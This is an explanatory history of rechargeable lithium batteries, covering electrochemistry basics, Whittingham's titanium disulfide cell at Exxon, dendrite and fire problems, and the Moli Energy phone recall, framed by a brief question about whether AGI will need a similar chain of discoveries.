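# Lithium-ion batteries from Whittingham's 1970s cells to Sony's 1991 product, and whether AGI needs a similar chain of discoveries

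## How a rechargeable battery works, and why lithium was hard to use

A lithium-ion battery is a rechargeable battery that stores energy by moving lithium ions (lithium atoms that have each lost an electron) between two solid materials. It powers phones, laptops and electric cars. The chemist M. Stanley Whittingham had a rechargeable lithium cell working at the oil company Exxon by 1976, but the first lithium-ion battery, made by Sony, did not go on sale until 1991. In between, researchers in Britain and Japan replaced both of the Exxon cell's electrodes, and no single group found both replacements.

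Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, to arrive in a similar way. They think several separate discoveries are still missing and that more effort on present methods will not produce them. The battery is a good comparison because chemists can state fairly exactly what each part did and what went wrong without it. Understanding their explanations takes a little electrochemistry.

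### The parts of a cell

A battery consists of one or more cells, each with two electrodes and an electrolyte between them. The negative electrode is called the anode and the positive electrode the cathode. Strictly, the two swap roles during charging, but battery chemists keep the names that fit discharge. As Goodenough explains in *The Pathway to Discovering Practical Cathode Materials for the Rechargeable Li+-ion Battery* (2019), the electrolyte splits the chemical reaction in two by carrying ions inside the cell and forcing electrons through an external circuit. The electrons can power a device as they flow through that circuit. If they could cross the electrolyte too, the reaction would run inside the cell and produce only heat.

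When a lithium-ion cell discharges, a lithium atom in the anode gives up an electron, which travels through the wire to the cathode and does work in the phone or motor on the way. The remaining lithium ion crosses the electrolyte and enters the solid cathode, where the arriving electron balances its charge. To charge the cell, an outside supply pulls electrons out of the cathode and pushes them into the anode, and the ions return through the electrolyte. Discharge happens spontaneously once the circuit is closed, but charging requires energy.

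Most cells also contain a separator, a thin porous sheet that keeps the electrodes from touching. Ions pass through the liquid in its pores. If the electrodes touch, or if something conductive grows through the sheet, electrons flow directly between the electrodes and the cell releases its energy at once.

A cell is rechargeable if both electrodes can return to their starting state many times. The first such cell was the lead-acid cell, which Gaston Planté demonstrated in 1859. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), its lead anode and lead oxide cathode both turn into lead sulfate on discharge, and charging turns them back.

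### Voltage, charge and energy

Every electrode material has a characteristic voltage, which chemists can only measure against some other electrode. For lithium batteries the convenient reference is lithium metal itself, set at zero. A cell's voltage is then a subtraction:

cell voltage = cathode's voltage against lithium − anode's voltage against lithium

Lithium cobalt oxide, the cathode material in Sony's cell, has a potential of about 4 V relative to lithium metal, and the cell's petroleum coke anode has a potential of about 0.5 V. The cell's voltage is the difference, about 3.5 V, which is close to the 3.6 V that *Brief History of Early Lithium-Battery Development* (Reddy, Mauger and colleagues, 2020) lists for the product. Replacing lithium metal with a safer anode therefore lowers the voltage, and recovering it requires a higher-voltage cathode.

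Energy is voltage times charge. One ampere-hour (a current of one ampere for an hour) delivered at one volt is one watt-hour, so a 3.6 V cell that delivers 2 ampere-hours stores 7.2 watt-hours. Dividing that energy by the cell's mass or volume gives its energy density, in Wh/kg or Wh/L.

How much charge a gram of material can deliver follows from its molar mass. A mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs, and since an ampere-hour is 3,600 coulombs, that comes to 26.8 ampere-hours. So

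charge per gram = 26.8 × (electrons per formula unit) ÷ (molar mass in grams)

Lithium gives up one electron per atom and weighs 6.94 g per mole, so one gram can supply 3.86 ampere-hours (Ah) of charge, the figure Reddy and colleagues also quote. Zinc gives up two electrons per atom but weighs 65.4 g per mole, so one gram supplies only 0.82 Ah. Lead also gives up two, but at 207 g per mole it supplies 0.26 Ah per gram.

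The same arithmetic shows how much a host material reduces an anode's capacity per gram. Carbon can hold one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, so, as Whittingham points out in *The Origins of the Lithium Battery* (2019), it takes 72 g of carbon to hold 7 g of lithium. Counting the weight of both, the anode delivers 0.34 Ah per gram, less than a tenth of the figure for lithium metal alone.

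A full cell's theoretical capacity per kilogram depends on the mass of everything that takes part in the reaction. For lead-acid, that means the lead, the lead oxide and the sulfuric acid, which together weigh about 643 g for every two moles of electrons. This gives 83 Ah/kg, or a theoretical maximum of about 167 Wh/kg at 2 V. Real cells store far less per kilogram because they also carry a case, a separator, metal foils or grids, and extra electrolyte. Even the cylindrical lithium-ion cells of 2019 reached less than a quarter of their theoretical energy density, according to Whittingham's figures. The theoretical maximum is still useful to calculate because better packaging can't raise a cell above it.

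### The limit that water sets

Before lithium, practically every rechargeable battery on the market used a water-based electrolyte. One advantage of water is that hydrogen ions, which Goodenough calls the most mobile working ions in any rechargeable battery, move well only in acidic or alkaline water. Water-based cells are also easy to manufacture, as Yoshino notes in *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (2019).

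Water in the electrolyte limits a cell's voltage, because above 1.23 V electricity can split water into hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. A charged cell with a higher voltage can therefore split its own electrolyte, even while it sits unused. Changing the acidity does not help, because it shifts the voltages for hydrogen and oxygen by the same amount and leaves the gap between them at 1.23 V. In practice, the gases form slowly on many surfaces, so a cell can go slightly above 1.23 V. Yoshino puts the working limit at around 1.5 V, and Goodenough also gives 1.5 V as the maximum for a single cell with a long shelf life.

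Lead-acid cells are an apparent exception, at about 2 V. They are unstable in principle but stable enough to use, because hydrogen forms exceptionally slowly on lead and oxygen forms slowly on lead oxide. The difference between what can react and what reacts fast enough to matter is much more extreme with lithium.

So older batteries had to connect several low-voltage cells in series. A 12 V car battery contains six lead-acid cells. Nickel-cadmium, which Waldemar Jungner described in 1899, gives about 1.2 V per cell, so matching one 3.6 V lithium-ion cell takes three of them, each with its own case and current-carrying metal. Portable devices used nickel-cadmium for a long time, but its use declined because cadmium is toxic. Nickel-metal hydride, which replaces the cadmium with a hydrogen-absorbing alloy, reached the market in 1989 at about the same voltage. Lead-acid remained cheap and heavy,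 and in 2019 Whittingham still described it as the battery with the largest market share. None of these chemistries got past the voltage limit, so engineers could pack more material into a cell but could not get much more energy from each electron.

### Why chemists wanted lithium

Lithium is the lightest metal, at 0.53 g per cubic centimetre, and one of the metals that give up an electron most easily. Its standard potential for reactions in water is −3.05 V, measured against the standard hydrogen electrode, which is defined as zero. Lithium therefore gives a high voltage with almost any cathode while adding very little weight.

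Lithium's advantage is mostly in weight. The metal is so light that a cubic centimetre of it delivers only about 2.1 Ah, compared with nearly 5.9 Ah for zinc. A lithium cell can still store more energy per litre than a water-based one, but only because of its higher voltage.

Lithium's potential of −3.05 V also rules out water as the battery's liquid. Measured against lithium, water in strong acid starts to yield hydrogen at 3.05 V and oxygen at about 4.3 V, and the electrodes of a water-based cell have to sit within or close to that range. Lithium metal sits at 0 V, three volts below it. Lead can work in water because it produces hydrogen slowly, but lithium reacts violently with water on contact, so a lithium battery needed a liquid with no water in it.

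Such a liquid had to dissolve lithium salts, let the ions move, flow easily, and stay liquid over a useful range of temperatures. It also had to survive contact with lithium metal, which reacts with most things, and with a strongly oxidizing cathode.

An answer came from outside battery research. William Harris, a doctoral student of Charles Tobias at Berkeley, wanted to electroplate metals. As Harris explains in *Electrochemical Studies in Cyclic Esters* (1958), chemists had plated only about 30 of the 70 known metallic elements from water. Metals such as lithium can't be plated this way because the water gives off hydrogen before the voltage gets low enough to deposit the metal. Harris studied a small family of ring-shaped organic solvents, including ethylene carbonate and propylene carbonate. They boil at high temperatures, have fairly low toxicity, are chemically stable, and separate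 the ions of a dissolved salt well.

In a brief test with lithium, Harris passed a current through propylene carbonate saturated with lithium bromide. Lithium metal formed on the electrode with only a little gas, at currents as low as 1 milliampere per square centimetre. The deposit bent the electrode, which was a sheet 0.06 mm thick.

Small amounts of contamination could spoil his trials with sodium. Sodium iodide in unpurified propylene carbonate, which contained about 0.2% water and up to 1% organic impurities, produced no metal. In the carefully purified solvent, a grey layer of sodium appeared once he raised the current to 10 milliamperes per square centimetre. With 0.75% water in a related solvent, γ-valerolactone, he got only gas.

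Harris had not built a battery, but plating lithium from a liquid is what happens at a lithium-metal anode during charging, so he had shown that half of the recharging reaction could run at room temperature. Carbonate solvents spread through the field over the following years, starting with propylene carbonate, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that battery makers still use carbonates. Chemists mostly didn't use ethylene carbonate, which is solid at room temperature, until about 1990, when they found that it was very important for the anode.

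### Disposable lithium cells

Electrolytes without water raised the voltage limit sharply. Yoshino gives 3 V or more per cell, and *History of the lithium-ion battery* gives 4 V or higher. For the same charge, raising the voltage from 1.2 V to 3.6 V triples the energy.

Companies achieved part of this gain early, in non-rechargeable cells. According to Reddy and colleagues, lithium cells with a sulfur dioxide cathode date from 1969. Matsushita followed in 1973 with a carbon-fluoride cathode, and Sanyo in 1975 with a manganese dioxide cell, first sold in a solar calculator. A lithium-iodine cell went into heart pacemakers in 1972 according to Reddy and colleagues, or in 1975 according to *Trends in Cardiac Pacemaker Batteries*.

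In the Sanyo chemistry, if each manganese atom takes up one lithium ion, the reacting materials weigh about 94 g per mole of electrons. At 3 V, they can deliver at most about 860 Wh/kg, five times the maximum for lead-acid.

In such a cell, the lithium reacts briefly with the organic liquid around it. The products form a thin film on the metal that stops the reaction but lets lithium ions through. Reddy and colleagues credit Harris with the first observation of such a film, the forerunner of what chemists now call the solid electrolyte interphase. *Trends in Cardiac Pacemaker Batteries* attributes the long shelf life of lithium cells to this film. They lose about 10% of their capacity in five years, while an alkaline cell loses as much in one. Like a lead-acid cell, a lithium cell lasts because a possible reaction is slow, but the margin is about three volts in the lithium cell and only a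 fraction of a volt in the lead-acid one.

When Yoshino began his own research at the chemical company Asahi Kasei in 1981, disposable lithium cells were an established product. Lithium metal, water-free electrolytes, separators and 3 V cells were all on sale, so the remaining obstacles lay in recharging. A disposable cell only has to move lithium from its anode to its cathode. Its cathode can therefore be a material like carbon fluoride, which ends up as lithium fluoride and carbon that do not readily recombine. A rechargeable cell also has to move the lithium back, so it needs a cathode that releases lithium intact and an anode that takes it back smoothly. Titanium disulfide had provided such a cathode at Exxon, but a lithium metal anode grows needles, called dendrites, that can short-circuit the cell.

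The table lists the main steps from Harris's thesis to Sony's product. "Intercalation" means the reversible insertion of ions into the gaps of a solid whose structure stays intact. A few dates differ between sources. For example, the Exxon cell went on sale in 1977 according to *History of the lithium-ion battery* and in 1978 according to Reddy and colleagues.

| Year | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
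| 1958 | Plating of lithium metal from propylene carbonate | Harris, Berkeley |
| 1969–1975 | First disposable lithium cells on the market | Matsushita, Sanyo and others |
| 1972 | Idea of a rechargeable lithium battery based on intercalation | Whittingham and colleagues, Exxon |
| 1976 | Working rechargeable cell with a lithium anode and a titanium disulfide cathode | Whittingham, Exxon |
| 1977 or 1978 | First sales of that cell | Exxon |
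| 1979–1980 | Lithium cobalt oxide cathode, at about 4 V against lithium | Goodenough and colleagues, Oxford |
| 1983 | Test-tube cell with a cobalt oxide cathode and an anode of conducting plastic | Yoshino, Asahi Kasei |
| 1985 | Patent on a cell with a carbon anode and a cobalt oxide cathode | Yoshino, Asahi Kasei |
| About 1990 | Ethylene carbonate electrolyte that lets graphite serve as the anode | Dahn and colleagues, Canada |
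| 1991 | First lithium-ion battery on sale | Sony |

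## Titanium disulfide and reversible storage of lithium

The disposable lithium cells of the early 1970s used up their cathodes. Whittingham's cell at Exxon had a cathode of titanium disulfide (TiS₂), a solid that takes in lithium during discharge and releases it during charging while keeping its structure.

### What intercalation means

In intercalation, chemists call the solid that takes in the ions the host. For titanium disulfide the reaction is

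x Li + TiS₂ ⇌ LiₓTiS₂, with x anywhere from 0 to 1

The lithium ion enters a gap in the titanium disulfide crystal, and its electron joins the crystal's own electrons. The titanium and sulfur atoms keep the same neighbours throughout.

An intercalation electrode keeps its host structure through charge and discharge. Other rechargeable electrodes break down and rebuild, like those of a lead-acid cell, which turn into lead sulfate and back.

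Chemists did not always know which kind of reaction they had. In 1972, as Whittingham recalls, battery scientists wrote the reaction of lithium with vanadium pentoxide as

V₂O₅ + 2 Li → V₂O₄ + Li₂O

Lithium ions enter the vanadium oxide and stay there, as LiₓV₂O₅. The manganese dioxide in ordinary dry cells takes up hydrogen in a similar way, so batteries already contained intercalation electrodes. But the equation showed lithium pulling oxygen out of the vanadium compound to form a separate oxide, and anyone who believed it had little reason to expect charging to restore the original solid.

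### From ion conductors to a battery

The idea came from research on solids that conduct ions. In 1967 Yao and Kummer published measurements on β-alumina, a sodium aluminium oxide with sodium ions between its layers. The ions moved about as fast as they do in a molten salt. Meng and Whittingham (2013), in *Introduction and Foreword to Focus Issue on Intercalation Compounds for Rechargeable Batteries*, trace some of the work that followed to Robert Huggins's group at Stanford, where Whittingham became a postdoctoral researcher in 1968.

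At Stanford, Whittingham wanted to measure how well β-alumina conducts sodium ions. He needed electrodes that both electrons and sodium ions could enter, which ruled out platinum because sodium ions can't cross into it. He used sodium tungsten bronze, an oxide that conducts electrons and holds a variable amount of sodium in tunnels through its crystal. For the lithium version of β-alumina, he used lithium vanadium oxides. He used these electrodes for measurement, but rechargeable batteries need the same kind.

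Chemists also already knew that titanium disulfide could hold lithium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Walter Rüdorff put lithium into it in 1965 using a solution of lithium in liquid ammonia, and reached Li₀.₆TiS₂. This was seven years before anyone at Exxon thought of the compound as a cathode. Jean Rouxel and colleagues demonstrated the effect further.

Whittingham joined Exxon's new research laboratory in New Jersey in September 1972. Batteries International's *Stanley Whittingham* (2016) describes a six-person group of chemists and physicists under Fred Gamble studying superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature. They were inserting atoms and molecules between the layers of tantalum disulfide to see how the superconducting temperature changed.

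When Whittingham put tantalum disulfide crystals into a solution of potassium hydroxide in water, potassium moved between the crystals' layers. Potassium metal reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen, but the potassium in the crystals did not, so it must have lost a great deal of energy on entering them. A battery could deliver that energy as current if the ions and electrons entered the crystal by separate routes.

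The group preferred lithium to potassium, which is dangerous to handle, and titanium to tantalum, which is much heavier. A mole of LiTaS₂ weighs 252 g and a mole of LiTiS₂ weighs 119 g, so switching to titanium more than doubles the charge per gram.

Working versions of the battery existed by December 1972, according to Battery Technology's *Fifty Years Later*. A month later Whittingham took at most ten minutes to explain the idea to a subcommittee of Exxon's board, and the company decided to invest within a week. Bell Laboratories began its own lithium programme in 1972, also with chemists and physicists from Stanford, and the two groups competed for a while. Several people with that training could probably have come up with the idea by then, though Whittingham says Exxon got the key patents early.

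### Why titanium disulfide suited the job

A crystal of titanium disulfide is a stack of sheets. Each sheet is a layer of titanium atoms strongly bonded to a layer of sulfur atoms on either side. Only weak attractions, called van der Waals forces, hold the sheets together, so lithium ions can push in between them without breaking any strong bonds.

The Academy lists seven properties that an intercalation cathode should ideally have. Titanium disulfide has most of them.

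| Requirement | Titanium disulfide |
|---|---|
| A large release of energy for each ion, constant from empty to full | 2.30 V when a quarter full, 2.04 V when three-quarters full |
| Room for many ions, with little change in structure | One lithium per titanium, with less than 10% expansion |
| Fast movement of ions through the solid | Diffusion coefficient of about 10⁻⁷ cm²/s |
| A reversible reaction | Works from either end, TiS₂ or LiTiS₂ |
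| Good conduction of electrons | Conducts like a metal |
| No dissolving in the electrolyte, and no uptake of solvent | Depends on the electrolyte, since layered sulfides also take in some organic molecules |
| Operation near room temperature | Yes |

Because titanium disulfide conducts electrons, the cathode needs no added carbon powder, which would take up space without storing lithium. At that diffusion coefficient, a lithium ion diffuses roughly 0.2 mm in an hour (the distance is about the square root of the product of the diffusion coefficient and the time). This is fast for a solid and allowed Whittingham to use thick electrodes and even single crystals.

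The lithium content of LiₓTiS₂ can also vary continuously from x = 0 to x = 1 while the material stays a single phase, meaning one solid with no internal boundary between lithium-filled and empty regions. In many other electrodes, a second compound has to form and spread through the first, which takes energy.

However, the voltage falls during discharge because the arriving electrons have to occupy higher and higher energy levels in the host. This slope is a mild defect, but it lets a user read the remaining charge from the voltage.

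The formula from the previous section gives the capacity. LiTiS₂ weighs 118.9 g per mole and exchanges one electron, so

26.8 ÷ 118.9 = 0.225 Ah per gram, or 225 mAh/g

At an average of about 2.17 V, lithium and titanium disulfide together have a theoretical maximum of roughly 490 Wh/kg. That is about three times the maximum for lead-acid, but little more than half the maximum for Sanyo's disposable manganese dioxide cell. Whittingham's cell could store considerably less energy than disposable lithium cells, but it could be recharged.

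### The first cells

Whittingham announced the battery in *Science* in 1976. The cell the Academy describes had a lithium metal anode and an electrolyte of lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate, the solvent from which Harris had plated lithium. It gave 2.5 V and an initial current of 10 mA per square centimetre.

The best-known result is a test of about 1,100 charge and discharge cycles, which Whittingham describes in his patent *Chalcogenide battery*, first filed in September 1973 and granted in the US in 1977. (Chalcogenides are compounds of sulfur, selenium or tellurium.) He discharged the cell to 20% of its capacity and then cycled it at 1 mA per square centimetre for 14 minutes at a time. Each cycle moved only 4% of the theoretical capacity, so the 1,100 cycles moved as much charge as 44 full ones. He then discharged the cell completely. The next charge restored over 80%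 of its theoretical capacity, and the following discharge delivered over 70%.

The cell also contained far more lithium than it needed. Its cathode had about 0.1 g of titanium disulfide, which can hold 6 mg of lithium, while its anode had 500 mg of lithium. With an eighty-fold surplus, a cell can lose lithium at the anode on every cycle without losing capacity. The test is therefore good evidence that the cathode lasts but weak evidence about the anode.

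The patent includes figures from an earlier cell by Broadhead and colleagues, which also used a layered compound, niobium diselenide, but only to hold the substance that reacted, such as iodine. After 1,100 cycles, that cell needed 5.50 V to charge and returned 1.45 V. Whittingham's needed 2.40 V and returned 1.75 V, so it wasted much less of its input energy.

Deeper cycling was harder. Another of Whittingham's cells delivered 94% of its theoretical capacity on its first discharge but averaged a little over 58% across 16 cycles at high currents.

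### A cathode that starts out full

Whittingham's patent also covers a cell that leaves the factory discharged, with all its lithium in the cathode as LiTiS₂. He told Batteries International that Exxon's patent attorney prompted this by asking why the inventors couldn't build the battery some other way. Manufacturers now assemble almost all lithium-ion batteries in the discharged state.

To make LiTiS₂, Whittingham left titanium disulfide powder for several days in a solution of butyllithium, a compound that gives up lithium readily. Martin Dines, also at Exxon, applied in 1974 to patent a method of putting lithium into layered compounds like titanium disulfide. LiTiS₂ is fairly stable in air, whereas lithium metal reacts with moisture and other gases, so workers could assemble the cell without a protective argon atmosphere. The anode could be a bare metal foil or grid. *Fifty years of lithium-ion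 batteries and what is next?* (Whittingham and Xiao, 2023) mentions a version with a copper anode and a LiTiS₂ cathode.

In his Nobel lecture, Whittingham says such cells could be built without lithium metal. During the first charge, however, lithium leaves the cathode and plates onto the foil, giving the cell a lithium metal anode. Avoiding the metal altogether would require an anode that is also a host for lithium, and the patent expressly excludes carbon from the materials it allows as the anode's active metal.

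By 1976 at the latest, Exxon had a cathode that already contained lithium, several years before the Oxford group found lithium cobalt oxide. But Exxon had no second host material to use as the anode, and the cathode's voltage was low. With a coke anode at 0.5 V, LiTiS₂ would have given about 1.7 V, less than half the voltage of Sony's cell.

### Exxon's battery business

Exxon Enterprises, the company's venture arm, took up the battery for use in electric cars, along with about three dozen other non-oil projects, from fax machines to lasers. The Academy lists the largest cells at 45 watt-hours, while Batteries International lists them at 45 ampere-hours, which at about 2.1 V would be twice as much energy. Exxon showed 6-by-4-by-1-inch cells at an electric vehicle show in Chicago in 1977.

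The products were much smaller. About two years after Exxon set up its Battery Division, Malachesky's *The Exxon Rechargeable Cells* described two button cells for solar watches and clocks, with capacities of 90 and 25 mAh. Their anodes were made of a lithium-aluminium alloy instead of the pure lithium that had caused fires in the laboratory.

A solar watch draws only 2 to 3 microamperes, or about 20 mAh a year, so the smaller cell could run one for over a year in complete darkness. In normal use, sunlight keeps recharging the cell, so it hardly discharges. Malachesky reported that the small cell survived 211 cycles at 5% of its capacity and still delivered 15 to 19 mAh on full discharges afterwards. With full discharges from the start, it lost about half its capacity in seven cycles. He blamed the alloy, which was mechanically unstable during deep discharge, so such a cell could run a watch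 but not a car.

Accounts differ on whether the watch was ever sold. InsideClimate News, which interviewed Whittingham and the division's former general manager Robert Hamlen, reports that the Swiss company Ebauches tested the cells in a hot oven for six months but that the watches were never made. Battery Technology reports that Ebauches sold them. According to Inside Science's *How Some Nobel Prize-Winning Battery Research Weathered the Test of Time*, Exxon made small batches of the cells for a Swiss clockmaker, who used them in solar timepieces.

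The cells aged well. Whittingham and Hamlen had kept four unused ones, made in 1978, and researchers at Rutgers University tested them about 35 years later. They still held more than half of their energy (Pereira, Amatucci and colleagues, 2015, *Lithium–titanium disulfide rechargeable cell performance after 35 years of storage*). A solar clock from 1977 was still running in Whittingham's office in 2019. Whittingham told Inside Science that the cells were very expensive and extremely well sealed. The storage test shows a long shelf life, and the clock shows that a cell can last for decades if it barely discharges, but neither shows how the cells perform under heavy use.

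### Why Exxon stopped

Exxon seems to have wound down its battery work gradually, and the end is hard to date. According to Batteries International, enthusiasm for electric cars had died out by the end of the 1970s, but according to Whittingham's lecture, Exxon was still building cells in the early 1980s. Malachesky was already offering to license the button-cell technology in his talk, and Exxon eventually licensed the battery to three companies, one each in Asia, Europe and the United States.

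The Academy says commercial development essentially halted because nobody could stop dendrites, a fire hazard, from forming on the lithium anode. This explains why Exxon had no car battery, but it doesn't quite explain why the company gave up the button cells, which already used the alloy.

The cost of making titanium disulfide may have hurt the business without ending it. Some histories say the material was expensive to make and gives off toxic hydrogen sulfide on contact with water. In the laboratory, Whittingham heated titanium wire and sulfur in a sealed quartz tube for 25 days. For larger amounts, Exxon had two big European companies make battery-grade material by reacting titanium tetrachloride gas with hydrogen sulfide. Whittingham and Xiao compare this with the manufacture of white paint pigment, which uses the same titanium compound with air. Companies kept patenting ways to make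 titanium disulfide, and Whittingham (2021), in *Lithium titanium disulfide cathodes*, lists one patent from 1977 and another from 1986. Sensitivity to moisture was a nuisance, but a factory that handles lithium metal has to keep water out anyway.

The people involved mostly cite the market. Hamlen recalls managers asking, "We're a multi-billion dollar company. Why do we need this?" Whittingham also thinks the market was too small and the invention too early. Camcorders, mobile phones and laptops had not yet created demand for small, light rechargeable batteries, and watch batteries were too small a business for a company of Exxon's size.

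Oil prices also fell after peaking in 1980, which led Exxon to cut costs. New managers wanted to return to oil and gas. One of them, Lee Raymond, recommended closing or selling many of the ventures, and the whole subsidiary had shut by the mid-1980s.

Exxon's hybrid car project used ordinary lead-acid batteries, so it did not face the problems of dendrites or titanium disulfide. Engineers delivered a working car to Toyota in 1981, but Exxon cancelled the project soon afterwards, partly because of a troubled acquisition. If a project with a working car and an interested manufacturer could not survive, a battery business that depended on the watch market probably would not have survived either, even with a safe anode.

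Exxon's retreat to oil therefore best explains the timing of its exit, but the anode better explains why it had so little to sell by then. InsideClimate News reports that by the late 1970s, before oil prices fell, Exxon Enterprises understood that a battery for a commercially viable electric car was many years away.

Work on titanium disulfide continued elsewhere. According to *Advances in Li-TiS2 cell technology*, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried various cathodes for spacecraft batteries and chose titanium disulfide because it was so reversible. At EIC Laboratories in Massachusetts, Holleck, Nguyen and Hurd (1990) built AA-size cells that averaged 2.1 V and 130 Wh/kg, well above the roughly 80 Wh/kg that the Academy gives for Sony's first lithium-ion battery. *Long cycle life rechargeable lithium/titanium disulfide cells* reports that AA cells lasted for over 600 full cycles in tests.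 Fresh cells did not vent (release gas through the casing) when crushed or short-circuited, but heavily cycled cells sometimes did.

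## Lithium metal, dendrites and fires

Titanium disulfide kept its structure as lithium went in and out, but a lithium metal anode has no host structure to hold the lithium. Each discharge dissolves part of the metal, and each charge redeposits it from ions in the liquid electrolyte onto a surface that reacts with the electrolyte.

### How a lithium anode fails

The same protective film, the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI), covers both disposable and rechargeable lithium anodes. The film does not conduct electrons, but during charging lithium ions cross it, pick up electrons from the metal and become new lithium underneath.

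The film is typically tens of nanometres thick. A cubic centimetre of lithium holds about 2.1 Ah, so a charge of 1 mAh per square centimetre adds a layer of metal about 5 micrometres thick beneath it, even if the lithium spreads evenly. The new layer is roughly a hundred times as thick as the film, so the film cracks. Ions reach the metal more easily through a crack than through intact film, so new lithium collects there and forms a bump.

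A bump tends to grow faster than the flat metal around it, partly because the electric field is stronger at its tip. The tip also reaches into liquid that still has plenty of ions, whereas plating can use up the ions near the flat surface faster than diffusion replaces them. Both effects strengthen as the charging current rises. Separators are often about 25 micrometres thick, and if all the lithium from that 1 milliampere-hour landed on a fifth of the surface, the deposit would be about that tall.

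Most needles never reach the cathode. During discharge the lithium in a needle dissolves again, and if it dissolves first at the base, the top breaks off. The fragment is still lithium metal, but it is no longer electrically connected to the anode and can't supply current. Berkowitz (2019), in *There's a lithium battery in your future*, describes how Shirley Meng's group at the University of California, San Diego, measured this loss. They sealed the inactive lithium from used cells in a flask and added water. Lithium metal reacts with water to produce hydrogen, but the lithium ions in the film do not, so the volume of gas showed how much metal the flask contained. Most of the inactive lithium was stranded metal, and little of it was in the film.

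Researchers measure such losses by Coulombic efficiency, the share of the charge stored in an electrode that comes back out. If an anode returns 99% of its lithium on each cycle and the cell has no extra lithium, the cell loses half its capacity in 69 cycles. At 99.9%, the same loss takes about 690 cycles. Extra lithium can hide the loss, as the eighty-fold surplus did in Whittingham's patent cell, but it adds weight and gives a fire more fuel.

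A needle that reaches the cathode causes a short circuit, and the cell turns its stored energy into heat. Reddy and colleagues give 52 to 65 Wh/kg for the lithium cell that Canada's Moli Energy sold in the late 1980s, or about 190 to 230 joules per gram. Warming a gram of battery by one degree takes roughly 1 joule, so a full discharge inside the cell could heat it by about 200 °C if no heat escaped. Lithium melts at 181 °C. The protective film breaks down well below that temperature, and the exposed lithium reacts with the electrolyte and releases more heat. Once the reactions produce heat faster than the cell loses it, they speed each other up, a process called thermal runaway.

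But needles may not be the usual cause of failure. Berkowitz notes that most work on preventing dendrites used idealized cells with lithium foil, and that researchers have rarely seen dendrites in real cells. Real anodes grow a mat of interwoven whiskers along the surface. In *Lithium-metal batteries*, Canter (2021) describes a cell that researchers cut open with a laser after 101 cycles under conditions like those in an electric car. They found large lithium deposits and a completely shredded separator, but no dendrites. An image in Sandia National Laboratories' *The hidden culprit killing lithium-metal batteries from the inside* shows that fast charging and discharging badly distorted the separator and left a build-up of reaction by-products.

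Histories of the 1970s and 1980s usually blame dendrites, but engineers at the time could not look inside a sealed cell in this way. Whittingham more carefully writes of "dendrites and/or finely divided lithium". A separator that stops dendrites might therefore not be enough to make a lithium metal anode last.

### Short circuits and the reactivity of lithium

Yoshino gives two reasons why companies failed to turn the disposable lithium cell into a rechargeable one. Dendrites easily cause short circuits, and lithium metal is highly reactive, which wore cells out through side reactions and created a risk of thermal runaway.

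In 1986, researchers at Asahi Kasei dropped a steel weight on a lithium metal cell, and 20 seconds later the cell began to burn intensely. A carbon-anode cell showed no sign of danger an hour after the same treatment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They developed the world's most powerful battery* (2019) describes the lithium metal cell's reaction as a violent explosion, but Yoshino's own account mentions only the fire.

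According to the caption in Yoshino's lecture, the burning cell was a primary (disposable) battery. It had not been recharged, so charging could not have produced any dendrites. The weight caused the short circuit, and the lithium burned. The test is good evidence that lithium metal is dangerous in a damaged cell, but it doesn't show how often recharging damages one.

Companies had been selling disposable lithium cells for well over a decade, so reactivity alone had not kept lithium off the market. Recharging makes the reactivity more of a problem because it turns smooth foil into fine whiskers, which expose more lithium to the electrolyte. A square centimetre of foil 50 micrometres thick exposes 1 square centimetre of lithium on its front face. The same amount of lithium in whiskers 1 micrometre across would expose about 200 square centimetres.

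Heat measurements in *Thermal safety of dendritic lithium against non-aqueous electrolyte* (2022) support this. The paper compared lithium dendrites of different surface areas in a common carbonate electrolyte and found that cells became less safe when the anode broke up into fine particles. An old rechargeable cell can therefore be more dangerous than a new one even if it has never had a short circuit. This may be why the titanium disulfide cells that passed crush tests when fresh sometimes vented after heavy cycling.

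### Exxon's fires and the aluminium alloy

According to the Academy, Exxon's laboratory had so many fires that the fire brigade threatened to charge it for the special chemicals needed to put out burning lithium. The Academy attributes the fires to dendrites, whiskers of lithium that grew during repeated charging. According to an article in Chemistry in Australia, however, the first fires happened because lithium reacts with air and water, and dendrites appeared later. Both kinds of fire are likely in a laboratory that handled lithium metal and also cycled cells.

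Exxon changed the electrolyte and added aluminium to the anode. Workers put sheets of lithium and aluminium into the cell, and the two metals formed an alloy when the electrolyte was added. During charging, lithium atoms then moved into the aluminium instead of piling up on a bare surface, so dendrites had much less chance to grow.

The alloy still held plenty of charge. A mole of LiAl weighs 33.9 g and can release one mole of electrons, so the alloy holds 0.79 Ah per gram. This is about a fifth as much as pure lithium but more than twice the 0.34 Ah per gram of fully charged carbon. The voltage loss was also modest, at a little under 0.4 V.

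The alloy's weakness was that aluminium nearly doubles in volume when it takes up that much lithium and shrinks again when the lithium leaves, so deep cycling breaks it apart. This is why full discharges wore out Exxon's button cells so quickly. *History of the lithium-ion battery* likewise describes the alloy as avoiding dendrites but shortening cycle life. For a phone or a car, Exxon therefore had to choose between a durable lithium metal anode that could catch fire and a safer alloy anode that broke apart with use.

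### Moli Energy

Moli Energy, a company near Vancouver, made the most serious attempt to sell lithium-metal batteries to the public. Jarratt (2020), in *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy, the Canadian pioneer*, traces the company to the laboratory of Rudi Haering, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, who founded it in 1977 with the university and the mining firm Teck. Moli aimed to be the first to make a business of rechargeable lithium batteries, not to invent one.

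Its cell, the Molicel, paired lithium metal with molybdenum disulfide, a layered compound like titanium disulfide. Molybdenum disulfide is found as an ore in British Columbia. Moli had the cell ready in 1984 but took another four years to bring it to market. Jarratt gives the cell's voltage as 2.2 V, and Reddy and colleagues give 1.8 V, which may be an average over the discharge.

By 1984 the company had more than 75 employees and planned two factories that would make 20 million cells a year. Jeff Dahn, who had written his doctorate on lithium and titanium disulfide under Haering, led its materials research from 1985 and later became research director. In 1988 the Japanese telephone company NTT launched the TZ-802, a mobile phone with a Moli battery.

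On 10 August 1989 one of these phones caught fire and gave its user minor burns. Jarratt reports a recall of 10,000 phones, while The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization* reports a recall of 10,000 batteries.

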